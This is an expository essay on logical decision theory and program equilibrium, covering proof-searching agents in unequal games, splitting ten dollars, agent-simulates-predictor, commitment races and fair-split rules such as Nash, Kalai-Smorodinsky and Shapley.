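In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is easy to choose which outcome a program should try to prove. Critch and colleagues consider a version with a third action, "encroach", which is even more tempting and harmful than defecting. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if both encroach. A sensible program might look first for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach if it finds neither. But the second search has to account for the failure of the first, and it isn't clear how to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem there.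 Critch and colleagues leave constructing such a program as an open problem.

Here the players agree on the order of the targets. But Barasz and colleagues note that in games where the players prefer different outcomes, programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot still have to bargain over which outcome to prove.

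## Why a utility-maximising proof searcher fails in unequal games

Unlike FairBot, which needs a programmer to choose the outcome to prove, an agent that compares utilities would ideally find the right outcome by itself, whatever the game. In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies, it does. One program can play both sides:

```
def U():
    return payoff[A(), A()]        # (C,C): 2    (D,D): 1
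```

Both calls return the same action, so the agent proves 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and it cooperates.

### A payoff of 2.1

Suppose the first player now gets 2.1 for mutual cooperation instead of 2. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player still ranks the four outcomes in the same order. But the world now has two different utilities, so it needs two programs:

```
def U1(): return payoff1[A(), B()]     # (C,C): 2.1
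def U2(): return payoff2[A(), B()]     # (C,C): 2
```

A searches for implications about U1(), and B searches for implications about U2(). If A could prove that B takes the same action, it could still prove that cooperating yields 2.1 and defecting yields 1. Proving that the actions match took one line in the symmetric game. For a disguised copy, the proof relied on both searches recording the same entries. Here the entries differ, because a proof that A()=C implies U1()=2.1 goes into A's table but not into B's. Unless the agents can connect their actions in some other way, both tables stay empty and each agent returns its default.

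Slepnev wrote in the discussion of *What a reduction of "could" could look like* that, as far as he could see, a slight asymmetry breaks everything. Another participant explained that the size of the change hardly matters, because the payoffs are part of the world program and the agent derives statements from that program, so a new number can change which derivations exist. A year later, in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a commenter called games between different programs "moderately difficult" but said researchers had no way to start on games with different payoffs.

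### Fallenstein's attempted proof

Fallenstein tried to connect the two actions with Löb's theorem, as Cousin it had done for programs that cooperate once they prove they act alike. Let S be "A()=C if and only if B()=C".

1. Suppose S has a short proof.
2. Slightly longer proofs then show that A()=C implies U1()=2.1 and that A()=D implies U1()=1. B has matching proofs, with 2 and 1.
3. Each agent takes the action with the higher proved utility, so both cooperate.
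4. Therefore S is true.

If PA could carry out this reasoning, it would prove that S holds if S is provable. By Löb's theorem it would then prove S, and both agents would cooperate.

Slepnev pointed out that PA cannot justify line 3. After proving that cooperating yields 2.1 and defecting yields 1, the agent cooperates only if it finds no proof of a higher utility for defecting. Fallenstein agreed, giving the example that if PA were inconsistent, the agent might also prove that defecting yields 42, and it would then defect. To prove "I will cooperate", PA would have to rule this out, which amounts to assuming its own consistency. A stronger theory would not help, since the agents would then need to know that that theory is consistent.

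Line 3 is true if PA is sound, but Löb's theorem requires PA to prove the implication. An outside observer who trusts PA learns only that the agents would cooperate if S had a short proof, and the argument gives no reason to think it does. Slepnev's earlier program avoids the problem because it cooperates whenever a suitable proof exists, whereas a maximiser's choice also depends on which proofs do not exist.

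### When the players want different things

Modal UDT, the version in provability logic, can still cooperate when a payoff changes from 2 to 2.1. It uses only the ranking of outcomes, and each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma has the same ranking with the roles swapped. If both agents test their actions in the same order, their formulas are also the same with the roles swapped, so PA proves that they act alike and both cooperate.

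A utility-maximising proof searcher fails when the players' rankings of the outcomes conflict. Suppose two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Y, these payoffs are swapped. If they choose differently, both get 0. Both players run modal UDT and test X first.

| World | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | X | 2, 1 |
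| 1 | X | Y | 0, 0 |
| 2 | Y | X | 0, 0 |
| 3 | Y | Y | 1, 2 |
| 4 and later | default | default | depends on the defaults |

At world 1, "X yields 2" has no counterexample for player 1 but has one for player 2, so only player 2 switches to Y. By world 4, each action has led to two different payoffs for each player, so neither player can prove what either action yields. If the programmer has made X the default for both, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, and the programmer's choice of default determines this split rather than the proof search.

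Changing one program can also prevent cooperation. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asked what happens in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma when the oracle agent meets a program that cooperates if PA proves the two act alike and defects otherwise. Slepnev argued that the oracle agent gives up and its opponent defects. The reader replied that one step of the argument would also show that PA cannot prove an agent acts like itself, and Slepnev withdrew the argument.

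In the chain of worlds, the outcome depends on whether the opponent also has a chicken rule. Without one, the opponent still cooperates at world 1, where its own chicken rule makes the oracle agent defect and get 3. At world 2 both defect and get 1 each. Defecting has now led to two different payoffs, so from world 3 onwards the oracle agent finds no provable utility for defecting and gives up, as Slepnev had concluded. If the opponent has the rule, as the reader had intended, and tests the actions in the same order, the two programs cooperate.

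### Repairs that favour an outcome in advance

Nesov proposed an agent that searches for a proof of a single statement of the form "A()=a implies U()=u, A()=b implies U()=v, and u is at least v", where a and b are the two actions in either order. The agent returns a as soon as it finds such a proof, and acts at random if it runs out of time. Nesov conjectured that it would cooperate with near-copies that have different time limits or differently written code, and would play correctly against programs that always take the same action.

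This agent doesn't need to know what the rest of its search would find. But a PA proof that it cooperates must show that a proof in favour of cooperating comes before any proof in favour of defecting. Nesov answered that PA can check all the shorter proofs. Fallenstein objected that this requires knowing a particular proof, or at least its length, whereas the argument from Löb's theorem assumes only that some proof exists. Nobody in the discussion proved the conjecture. The design also favours whichever comparison comes first in the search order, which may be spurious.

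A modified version reads all proofs up to its limit and cooperates if any of them shows that cooperating yields more utility than defecting. Otherwise, it defects. This closes the gap in Fallenstein's argument, because a single proof is now enough to make the agent cooperate, whatever else it proves. Two such agents cooperate even when one of them gets 2.1.

Slepnev objected that this agent does not maximise utility, since a proof that cooperating is better makes it cooperate but a proof that defecting is better has no effect. Fallenstein replied that the design favours defection if anything, because the agent defects unless it finds a reason not to. Fallenstein also claimed, and Slepnev accepted, that the agent would defect against a program that always cooperates, since a consistent PA could not prove both that defecting is better and that cooperating is better. This is wrong because of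 spurious proofs. Against such a program, the agent faces the five-and-ten problem, with cooperating in place of the 5. PA proves both that defecting yields 0 and that it yields 3, so the agent cooperates and gets 2 when it could have had 3.

Fallenstein extended the design to all games in which each player has two actions. The agent plays its safest action, the one with the highest worst-case payoff, unless it can prove that the other pays more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the safest action is to defect, so this is the same agent. Fallenstein thought that it also handles two other standard games:

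- **Stag Hunt:** Two hunters do best if they hunt a stag together, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing, while hunting hares is safe. Two copies hunt the stag.
- **Chicken:** Two drivers head towards each other, and each would prefer the other to swerve. Two copies both swerve.

The rule makes the safe action the default, so only the other action needs a proof. With three or more actions, there is no longer a single alternative. Slepnev argued that the programmer would have to pick one, perhaps the outcome that some theory of fairness recommends, which leaves the bargaining problem unsolved.

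Fallenstein also had a self-described vague idea for larger games, which was to put the strategies in a fixed order. If the agent proves that strategy X yields more utility than every strategy below it, it plays X or something higher in the order. PA may be able to prove this weaker prediction without assuming its own consistency, because finding further proofs could only move the agent upwards. But someone still has to choose the order, and in a bargaining game each player would want its own preferred outcome at the top.

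### Defaults that do not fit together

Fallenstein stopped recommending these designs after considering two agents with mismatched defaults. In the following game, each number is the payoff that both agents receive.

| | Agent 2 plays left (default) | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays up (default) | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 1 plays down | 1 | 0 |

The defaults are also the safest actions. Both agents prefer the outcome where agent 1 plays up and agent 2 plays right, and agent 1 does better with up whatever agent 2 does. So agent 2 only has to notice that agent 1 will play up, and then play right.

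Agent 2 cannot prove that right yields 3. Agent 1 plays up because it finds no proof in favour of down, and PA can't prove that such a search fails without proving its own consistency. In the chain of worlds, both agents abandon their defaults at world 0 and get 0, which is a counterexample to "right yields 3". They end up playing their defaults, up and left, and get 2 each. Fallenstein worried more generally that such agents can't reach an outcome in which only one of them keeps its default, or at least that nobody could prove that they can. Bargaining does not cause the failure here, since the two agents have identical interests.

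### Slepnev's general argument

Slepnev doubted that a better repair would turn up, and gave a general reason:

1. If a utility-maximising program played every game well against itself, its results would define a single solution to every bargaining problem.
2. Such a solution is very unlikely to exist.
3. Such a program is therefore very unlikely to exist.

He made an exception for games in which players can transfer utility to each other, for instance as money that they all value equally. He thought the Shapley value solved these games. It gives each player the average amount it adds to the groups it could join.

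The first premise depends on what it means to play well. Producing a single outcome isn't enough, since any deterministic program does that when it plays itself, even if it picks actions alphabetically. The outcome should at least be efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. But even a symmetric game can have many efficient outcomes. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10 instead of 3, while two cooperators still get 2 each. If each player independently cooperates with probability 4/7, they average about 3.29 each. If exactly one player defects and chance decides which, they average 5 each. Players who choose their programs at random can reach this average in equilibrium, but only if there is no limit on the programs' complexity. Any other division of the 10 is just as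 efficient. Symmetry is a reason to choose 5 each, but in an unequal game there may be no similar reason to choose one division over another.

Some games also require randomness. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so when a deterministic program plays its copy, the same player loses every time. The post proves that whatever mixture of modal agents one player uses, the other can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The game therefore has no equilibrium unless the agents themselves can randomise. If they can, each shows heads half the time. The first premise still holds, but the single solution then consists of average payoffs.

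The second premise is too strong if it means that nobody can define a unique solution. Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) gives criteria that select one equilibrium in any noncooperative game (one without binding agreements). Their theory also covers bargaining, because one can rewrite any cooperative game as a noncooperative one. A programmer could build this theory into an agent. But Harsanyi published another in 1995, in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, and two programs that follow different theories may still fail to agree.

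Any such theory also has a drawback. Norde and colleagues (1996) proved in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency* that, for two broad classes of games, no rule that selects among the equilibria meets all three of these conditions: it always gives an answer, it maximises utility when there is only one player, and it is consistent. A rule is consistent if, when some players commit to the actions it gives them, it still gives the others the same actions in the smaller game that remains.

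The second premise is more plausible if it means that competent reasoners would not all reach the same solution independently. Slepnev relied on the state of the literature here, so his argument gives reason for doubt but does not prove impossibility. He also tried and failed to turn John Nash's 1953 bargaining solution into a form of utility maximisation.

### Facts that the game leaves out

One participant in the 2010 discussion expected a solution to bargaining to come with a theory of decisions under uncertainty. Another replied that game theorists had already tried adding uncertainty to games and that it was not enough. This second participant also suggested that some games have no definite answer because their descriptions omit the facts that would settle them in practice.

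Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model of 1982 is an example. Two players take turns proposing how to split a dollar until one accepts, and delay makes the dollar worth less to them. If player 1's share keeps a fraction d1 of its value each round and player 2's keeps d2, and player 1 proposes first, player 1 gets

(1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

With d1 at 0.9 and d2 at 0.8, player 1 gets about 71 cents. If we swap the two numbers, player 1 gets about 36 cents. A description that lists only the possible splits leaves out the players' patience, so it isn't enough to determine the result.

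For an updateless agent, the missing fact may be how likely it was to be in the other player's position. *The true prisoner's dilemma with skewed payoff matrix* describes a human playing against a machine that values only paperclips. If both cooperate, humanity loses two billion lives and the machine loses two paperclips. In a second game, between a different human and machine, mutual cooperation loses the human 2 cents and the machine 100 paperclips. If the player with less at stake cooperates in each game while the other defects, the humans lose 8 cents in total and the machines lose eight paperclips.

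A commenter argued that if an updateless agent was equally likely to be on either side, it should give way when it has less at stake, even if only one game ever takes place. Another objected that a player who knows of one unequal game has no evidence that the reversed game was equally likely. Who should give way depends on these prior probabilities, which the payoff table does not include.

Players may also be able to avoid the worst outcomes without agreeing on a solution. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs that can renegotiate guarantee each player at least their lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes. In the game with X and Y, each player would get at least 1 instead of risking 0.

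Fallenstein aimed only to handle symmetric games, where the players can limit their comparison to outcomes in which they all choose the same strategy, and pick the best one without any theory of bargaining. Slepnev replied that an agent that does this, and also maximises its utility against an opponent with a fixed action, is not a best reply to itself. His example was a game in which two programs split ten dollars and one of them always demands nine.

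## Splitting ten dollars with a more predictable opponent

In Slepnev's example, two players divide ten dollars. Each names a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10 without communicating. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise both get nothing. For example, if one player names 4 and the other names 3, they get $4 and $3. If both name 6, they get nothing.

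### A program that asks for nine

Suppose the agent from 2010, which reads every proof up to its length limit and takes the action with the highest proved utility, plays against a one-line program:

```
def B(): return 9

def U():
    mine, theirs = A(), B()
    return mine if mine + theirs <= 10 else 0
```

The agent proves that A()=1 implies U()=1 and that every other demand implies U()=0. It returns 1, so it gets $1 and the other program gets $9. The agent doesn't rely on a spurious proof, and no other demand would have earned it more. If the other program always demands some amount b below 10, the agent demands 10 − b. Against "return 10", every demand earns the agent nothing, so 9 is the largest fixed demand it has a reason to accept.

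When the agent plays a copy of itself, both calls return the same number. The agent proves that A()=a implies U()=a for demands up to 5 and U()=0 for higher demands, so it demands 5. The table gives the payoffs for each pairing, listing the payoff of the program on the left first.

| | A | return 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| return 9 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

An owner who expects to face A does better by submitting "return 9" than by submitting A. This is why Slepnev said, in the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, that such an agent is not a best reply to itself. A better proof search would not help, because the argument relies only on the agent returning 5 against its copy and maximising its payoff against an opponent that returns a fixed number. Two copies of any program with both properties can't form a program equilibrium.

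In the Prisoner's Dilemma these properties don't conflict. The best reply to any fixed action there is to defect, which also punishes an opponent that defects. In the ten-dollar game, the best reply to a greedy demand rewards the opponent for making it. If programs met at random and the more successful ones became more common, "return 9" would spread until only a fifth of the population ran A. Both programs would then average $1.80, compared with $5 in a population that ran only A.

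### A person who expects to be simulated

In the version of Slepnev's game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, the opponent is a human whom the agent can fully simulate. The human doesn't know how the agent works but remembers hearing that it is a very powerful predictor. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and ask for 1. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1.

The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent knows everything about the human's reasoning and the human knows just one general fact about the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe the human's position as a kind of "epistemic high ground" and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. Slepnev called the result the "stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligent players could presumably agree on $5 each, but either of them would get only $1 against this human.

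The human also takes a risk by demanding $9, because they get nothing if the opponent asks for $5 regardless. Demanding $5 would earn them $5 against either kind of opponent, so demanding $9 is the better bet only if they are more than 5/9 (about 56%) sure that the opponent will give way.

### Whether taking one dollar is a mistake

In the 2010 discussion, Fallenstein agreed that an agent should ideally be a best reply to itself, but thought this mattered most in a contest like Robert Axelrod's, where people submit programs to play against each other. It seemed less decisive for an agent whose world program describes the whole universe. If that agent meets a rock that "demands" $9, asking for $5 gets it nothing, while asking for $1 gets it $1.

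The usual reason to refuse is that giving way would encourage others to leave such rocks around. Fallenstein's answer depended on how the rock got there:

- **Someone left it after working out how the agent reasons.** That person's reasoning is then part of the world program, so the agent's choice affects whether the rock is there at all. An updateless agent should not conclude that taking 1 is best, even if it has already seen the rock.
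- **The rock is there for some other reason.** It would then be there whatever the agent did, and refusing would only waste a dollar.

A policy-choosing agent handles the deliberate case well if the world program states the dependence openly:

```
def U():
    policy = A()                           # a reply to each possible demand
    theirs = 9 if policy[9] == 1 else 5    # chosen after reading A
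    mine   = policy[theirs]
    return mine if mine + theirs <= 10 else 0
```

The agent proves that it gets 1 if its policy is to ask for 1 when the opponent asks for 9, and that it gets 5 if its policy is to always ask for 5. It adopts the second policy and never faces a demand for 9, just as the agent that refuses retro blackmail never faces the virus.

If the agent can't tell the cases apart, the better choice depends on their probabilities. Let q be the probability that the opponent is a rock left by chance. Giving way earns 1 in either case, while asking for 5 earns 5(1 − q) on average, so asking for 5 is better if q is below 0.8.

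Fallenstein could not formalise the argument and was unsure about the chance case in particular. The deliberate case also has a problem, because a person who reasons about the agent is a fixed program in this setting. An agent with enough computing power can trace that program and prove that it returns 9, and then a deliberate 9 looks the same to the agent as one left by chance.

### Agent simulates predictor

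The same problem arises with a single player. Gary Drescher, who took part in the early discussions of UDT, described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Slepnev formalized it in May 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". In the version below, the predictor looks for a proof of at most N symbols that the agent takes one box, and fills the hidden box only if it finds such a proof.

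```
def P():                                   # the predictor
    for s in all_strings_up_to(N):
        if s is a valid proof of "A()=1":
            return 1
    return 2

def U():
    hidden = 1_000_000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return hidden + (1_000 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent is the same as before, with its own limit M. Since P() takes no input and always halts, PA can prove what P() outputs by writing out each step of its run. The run covers every string up to length N, so with an alphabet of ten symbols the proof has more than 10^N symbols. Suppose M is large enough to include this proof.

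1. The agent finds the record, which proves what P() returns. Let h be the amount that this puts in the hidden box.
2. The agent proves that A()=1 implies U()=h and that A()=2 implies U()=h + 1,000.
3. Suppose the agent returned 1. If PA is sound, h would then be the only utility it had proved for action 1. But it has also proved at least h + 1,000 for action 2, so it would return 2, which is a contradiction.
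4. The agent therefore returns 2. "A()=1" is false, so the predictor finds no proof of it and leaves the hidden box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A program that consists only of "return 1" gets $1,000,000, because PA can prove its output in a few lines.

A much weaker proof-searching agent can also get the million. Let M be a million and N be 10^(10^100), so that a complete record of the agent's run fits within the predictor's limit. The agent can argue in general terms that if it returns 1, the predictor will find the record that proves it. If this argument fits within M, the agent proves that A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000. As in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, soundness rules out a proof of a higher utility for taking both boxes, so the agent takes only one box.

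The weak agent gets $999,000 more because it proves only how the prediction depends on its action. The strong agent proves what the prediction is, and whatever it is, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. The prediction is unfavourable only because the strong agent reasons this way, but the agent treats the prediction as fixed in its proofs.

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested that a predictor with a one-sided search should reach cooperation the way FairBot does. Another replied that the agent would still take both boxes unless its own search were one-sided too. An agent with such a search takes one box if it proves P()=1, and otherwise takes both. Each program then acts on a proof about the other, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem the agent gets the million if both search limits are large enough. But like FairBot, this agent doesn't compare utilities.

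### A predictor with stronger axioms

In the version above, the predictor leaves the hidden box empty because its search fails, as it might for any program too complicated for it, and not because it proves that the agent takes both boxes. To repeat the argument that the agent takes both boxes, the predictor would need to use the soundness of PA, which ZFC can prove but PA cannot.

So let the predictor search ZFC proofs up to length N, and let the agent use an oracle to search all PA proofs, however long. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one. ZFC can prove the following:

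1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its result, whatever that is.
2. If the predictor expects one box, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If the predictor expects two boxes, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000. It finds no proof of anything better, because PA is sound and nothing better is available. It takes both.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case.

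This proof is short enough for the predictor to find if N is reasonably large. The predictor then knows that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the hidden box empty.

If the two programs swap theories and search limits, the agent gets the million. The agent can prove in ZFC that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, so taking one box yields $1,000,000. The predictor, which searches all PA proofs, finds the record of the agent's run and fills the box.

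| Agent's search | Predictor's search | Boxes taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | two | $1,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs | one | $1,000,000 |

*Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gets the same two results when neither side has a length limit. One side has a halting oracle for ZFC, and the other has a more powerful oracle for PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this test", where a program can run the test on any number. The results therefore don't depend on the predictor running out of time.

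The agent that takes both boxes reasons in PA, which proves that taking one box yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. The agent therefore gets no sign that something is wrong, as it would from two conflicting proofs or from none at all. This weakens the defense that the predictor may be unreliable from the agent's point of view because PA can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent.

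The human in the ten-dollar game is in the same position as the predictor that uses ZFC. In a later discussion of Chicken, one participant refused to swerve against a UDT agent with far more computing power, expecting the agent to foresee this and swerve. The participant claimed to predict the agent better than it could predict itself, because the participant assumed that PA is consistent and the agent could not prove this.

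### The complaint that the problem is unfair

Agent simulates predictor is an unfair problem by the definition given earlier. A program that returns 1 immediately gets the million, but one that returns 1 only after a computation the predictor can't follow gets nothing for the same action. The guarantee for fair problems therefore doesn't apply. But the clearest examples of unfair worlds penalize agents for a particular feature, such as using proofs. Here the predictor only has limited computing power, as any real predictor would.

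One participant in the 2010 discussions made a stronger version of the complaint, arguing that the predictor is just a rock with "two boxes" written on it, because its output does not depend on the agent's decision. The human is likewise a rock with "9" written on it. On this view, it is not paradoxical that an agent does badly when it meets an unfavourable rock.

Thirteen years later, another commenter replied that neither opponent is a rock, because both reach their answers by reasoning about the agent. The predictor can reason that the agent will simulate it, take the result as given and then prefer both boxes, whatever the result. The human can reason the same way about a demand for 9. Both might answer differently if they faced a different kind of agent.

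An earlier reply conceded that the prediction does not depend on the agent in UDT's sense. But the dispute is about whether UDT has the right notion of dependence, so it seems that applying UDT's own notion can't settle it. The complaint explains why the theorem about fair problems fails here, but it doesn't show that $1,000 is the best an agent could do, and a much weaker agent gets the million.

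### Stopping early

An agent that knows the trap could decline to simulate the predictor and take one box after a short argument that the predictor can follow. Slepnev replied that the task was to find a general theory that would do this automatically, and that existing versions of UDT had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". The agent can't prove that the predictor will keep up with it, because during its search it doesn't know that it will need only a small part of its computing power.

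A reader asked whether the agent could prove that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. It could, but the algorithm has no way to act on this conclusion. To get the million, the agent would have to ignore a valid proof because of its length, but its rule is to use every proof it finds.

The programmer could lower the agent's limit M, but would need to know how powerful the predictor is. A low limit would also make the agent miss long proofs in problems where they help. In some cases no limit works. One is the *limited predictor problem*, a variant in which the predictor runs the agent for at most N steps and predicts that it will take both boxes if it has not finished by then.

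An agent with a halting oracle can solve the problem. The oracle does the hard computation instantly, so the agent's running time is provably short. If that time is below N, the oracle confirms that the predictor will finish running the agent and predict it correctly, and the agent takes one box.

Without an oracle, the agent can fail because N takes too many symbols to write. Suppose N is a number with 50 random digits. The digits appear in the world program, so a proof about that program has to contain them and is longer than 50 symbols. An agent that searches strings in order of length will try more than 10^50 strings before it reaches such a proof. That is more than N, so the predictor will already have stopped. The problem doesn't arise for a number like 10^(10^100), which is much larger but takes only a few symbols to write.

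### Choosing before simulating

Another reader asked why the agent doesn't take one box for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging. In that problem it hands over $100 even after seeing the coin land on the losing side, so it might also take one box after working out that the box is empty.

When the agent chooses a policy, it sets aside observations such as the coin's result, but it uses every theorem it can prove, including the prediction. To treat the prediction like the coin's result, it would have to be *logically updateless*, which means choosing without relying on certain facts that it could prove.

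It can't disregard all of them, because it needs proofs to evaluate any policy. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* lets an early stage of the agent's reasoning choose the policy, which gives the right answer in agent simulates predictor, but calls this "just a dirty trick". A commenter argued in reply that no general rule can determine how early to choose. The agent needs to choose after it has learned enough to choose well, but before it learns the facts it should disregard.

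In the ten-dollar game, a logically updateless agent could adopt a policy of asking for 5 whatever the other player demands. A human who understood this would ask for 5. But the agent would get nothing against a program that always asks for 9, or against a human who wrongly expects the agent to ask for less.

### The race to commit first

"Return 9" has the advantage because it fixes its demand without learning anything about its opponent, while the proof-searching agent learns everything it can before fixing its own. If two agents both understand this, each has a reason to fix its demand before it learns about the other.

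*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) described this as a general danger for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would leave it worse off, no matter what led to the threat. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then does best by swerving.

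Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and, when it chooses, adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far. "First" here refers to that order of learning rather than to clock time, so "Return 9" is first even if its programmer wrote it years after the other program. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to do it as soon as possible.

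Agents that make commitments without knowing about each other may make incompatible ones. If two programs both return 9, neither gets anything. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above its opponent's share in Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. Many years later they meet and go to war, although each intended only to defend itself.

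Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit carelessly, because they have an incentive to commit before they have thought enough to see this problem coming. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each benefits individually from committing earlier. To the objection that costly fights over threats are rare among people, Kokotajlo answers that people can't bind themselves as firmly as a program that can rewrite its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious.

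One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others decide. The proposer acknowledged that this remedy could create new races.

Another commenter thought updateless agents should avoid the problem altogether, because a race occurs only if accurate information about an opponent can harm an agent, and an updateless agent can acquire the information without letting it change its policy. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* replies that the agent still has to decide in advance which facts about others may influence its choice. Any rule for this depends on the agent's prior beliefs, so updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. For example, when facing the rock with a 9 on it, an agent that starts out 90% sure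 that such rocks are there by chance takes the dollar, while one that is only 70% sure refuses it.

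## Choosing a fair split and enforcing it

Two programs that divide ten dollars need a split to aim for and a way to stop either owner from gaining by submitting a greedier program. Slepnev treated these as separate problems of fairness and enforcement. When Fallenstein tried to make utility maximisers cooperate through Löb's theorem, Slepnev objected that this only moved an old idea to a different means of enforcement, in the hope that doing so would produce a standard of fairness.

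### Two ways to enforce the same split

Suppose both owners have settled on $6 for player 1 and $4 for player 2. The following program enforces that split by comparing texts:

```
target = {1: 6, 2: 4}

def P(me, my_text, their_text):
    if their_text == my_text:
        return target[me]
    return 10                  # leaves the other player nothing
```

If an owner submits a different program, the other player's program demands $10 and that owner gets nothing. The programs can also enforce the split by replacing the comparison with a search for a proof that player 1 demands $6 and player 2 demands $4. As with two FairBots, Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists, so the players again get $6 and $4.

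The second version works for programs with different texts, but they still need the same target. If each program aims at $6 for its own owner and $4 for the other, neither finds a proof. Both then demand $10 and get nothing, as they would if they compared texts.

Slepnev's enforcement methods also included Dai's proposal that the agents jointly build a single successor to carry out the agreed plan. He thought any of these methods could implement almost any concept of fairness. When owners can talk beforehand, one conversation may settle both the split and its enforcement. Oesterheld described such a case to Filan, in which one owner shows the other a program that already contains the split and asks them to submit the same one.

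Nesov suggested a program that needs no agreed target. It goes through all pairs of demands, starting with the best for its owner, and makes its own demand from the first pair it can prove. In the ten-dollar game, two such programs with unlimited searches both demand 10 and get nothing. In the chain of worlds from provability logic, the first pair on each program's list counts as provable at world 0, so both demand 10 there. From world 1 onwards, "both demand 10" is the only pair without a counterexample, so each program works down its list to that pair and demands 10. PA proves that they will do this. Nesov acknowledged that his scheme did not solve the bargaining problem.

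### How many splits programs can make stable

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) proved a "folk theorem" that programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In a two-player game where both can randomise, that payoff is also the most a player can guarantee itself.

In his proof, every owner submits the same program, which contains the target outcome and a separate punishment for each player. Each copy compares the submitted texts in order. If player 3's text differs, for example, the other copies carry out the punishment for player 3, who then gets no more than the guaranteed minimum. If all the texts match, each copy plays its part in the target outcome. The players randomise independently, so the theorem does not cover average payoffs that require a shared coin toss.

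The theorem rules out no outcome in the ten-dollar game, because a player who demands 10 holds the other to zero, and every outcome gives both players at least that. With whole-dollar demands there are 66 possible pairs of payoffs, and programs can make all of them stable. Of these, 11 use the full ten dollars and 55 waste some of it. For example, two programs can hold each other to $3 and leave $4 unclaimed, because if either owner asks for more, the other's program demands 10. A split of $9 and $1 is just as stable, since the owner who gets $1 would get nothing by asking for more.

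### Rules for picking one split

The players' positions in the ten-dollar game are identical, so most rules for a fair split recommend $5 each. A sale shows how the rules differ. Player 1 owns a radio worth $2 to player 1 and $10 to player 2. If they trade at price p, player 1 ends up with p dollars and player 2 gains 10 − p. They are again dividing ten dollars, but player 1 keeps the $2 radio if they fail to agree.

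The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over the *disagreement point*, what they get without a deal. Here the product is (p − 2)(10 − p), which is largest at a price of $6, where each player gains $4. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues that plausible axioms support this solution, so agents that cannot communicate might all settle on it because it stands out.

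The solution depends on utilities, which may not be proportional to money. Suppose player 2's utility is the square root of the dollars gained, so that $4 is only twice as good as $1. The product is now largest at a price of $7.33. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, which puts the price at $6.94. Player 1 prefers the first rule and player 2 the second. If each program accepts only the price set by the rule that favours its owner, there is no sale, although the prices are only 39 cents apart.

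Before he concentrated on proofs, Slepnev tried a rule of his own that divides each player's utility by its range across all efficient outcomes and then maximises the sum. With the square-root utility, the price is $7.50. If both players value dollars equally, every price gives the same sum, so the rule doesn't select one. A worse problem, which Dai pointed out, is that the rule doesn't account for what a player can get without a deal. If the radio were worth $8 to player 1, the efficient outcomes and the $7.50 price would stay the same, so player 1 would keep the radio. Treutlein likewise warns that a compromise based on rescaled utilities can leave an agent worse off than no compromise.

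For games with transferable money, Slepnev chose the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the players could join the group. If player 1 joins first, it adds the $2 that the radio is worth to it, and player 2 then adds $8. If player 2 joins first, it adds nothing, and player 1 then adds $10. Player 1 gets (2 + 10)/2 = $6, and player 2 gets (8 + 0)/2 = $4. The Nash solution gives the same split if the players value dollars equally.

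### Slepnev's procedure and the three-player counterexample

Slepnev combined the Shapley value with text comparison in a program he called Freaky Fairness. He meant it to work in any game where players can transfer money, whatever the number of players. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the security value of every group of players, which is the total that the group can guarantee itself.
2. Sort the other players into friends, who submitted an exact copy of Freaky Fairness, and enemies, who did not.
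3. If there are no enemies, play the outcome with the highest total and share the money according to the Shapley value. Otherwise, hold the enemies' combined payoff down to their security value.

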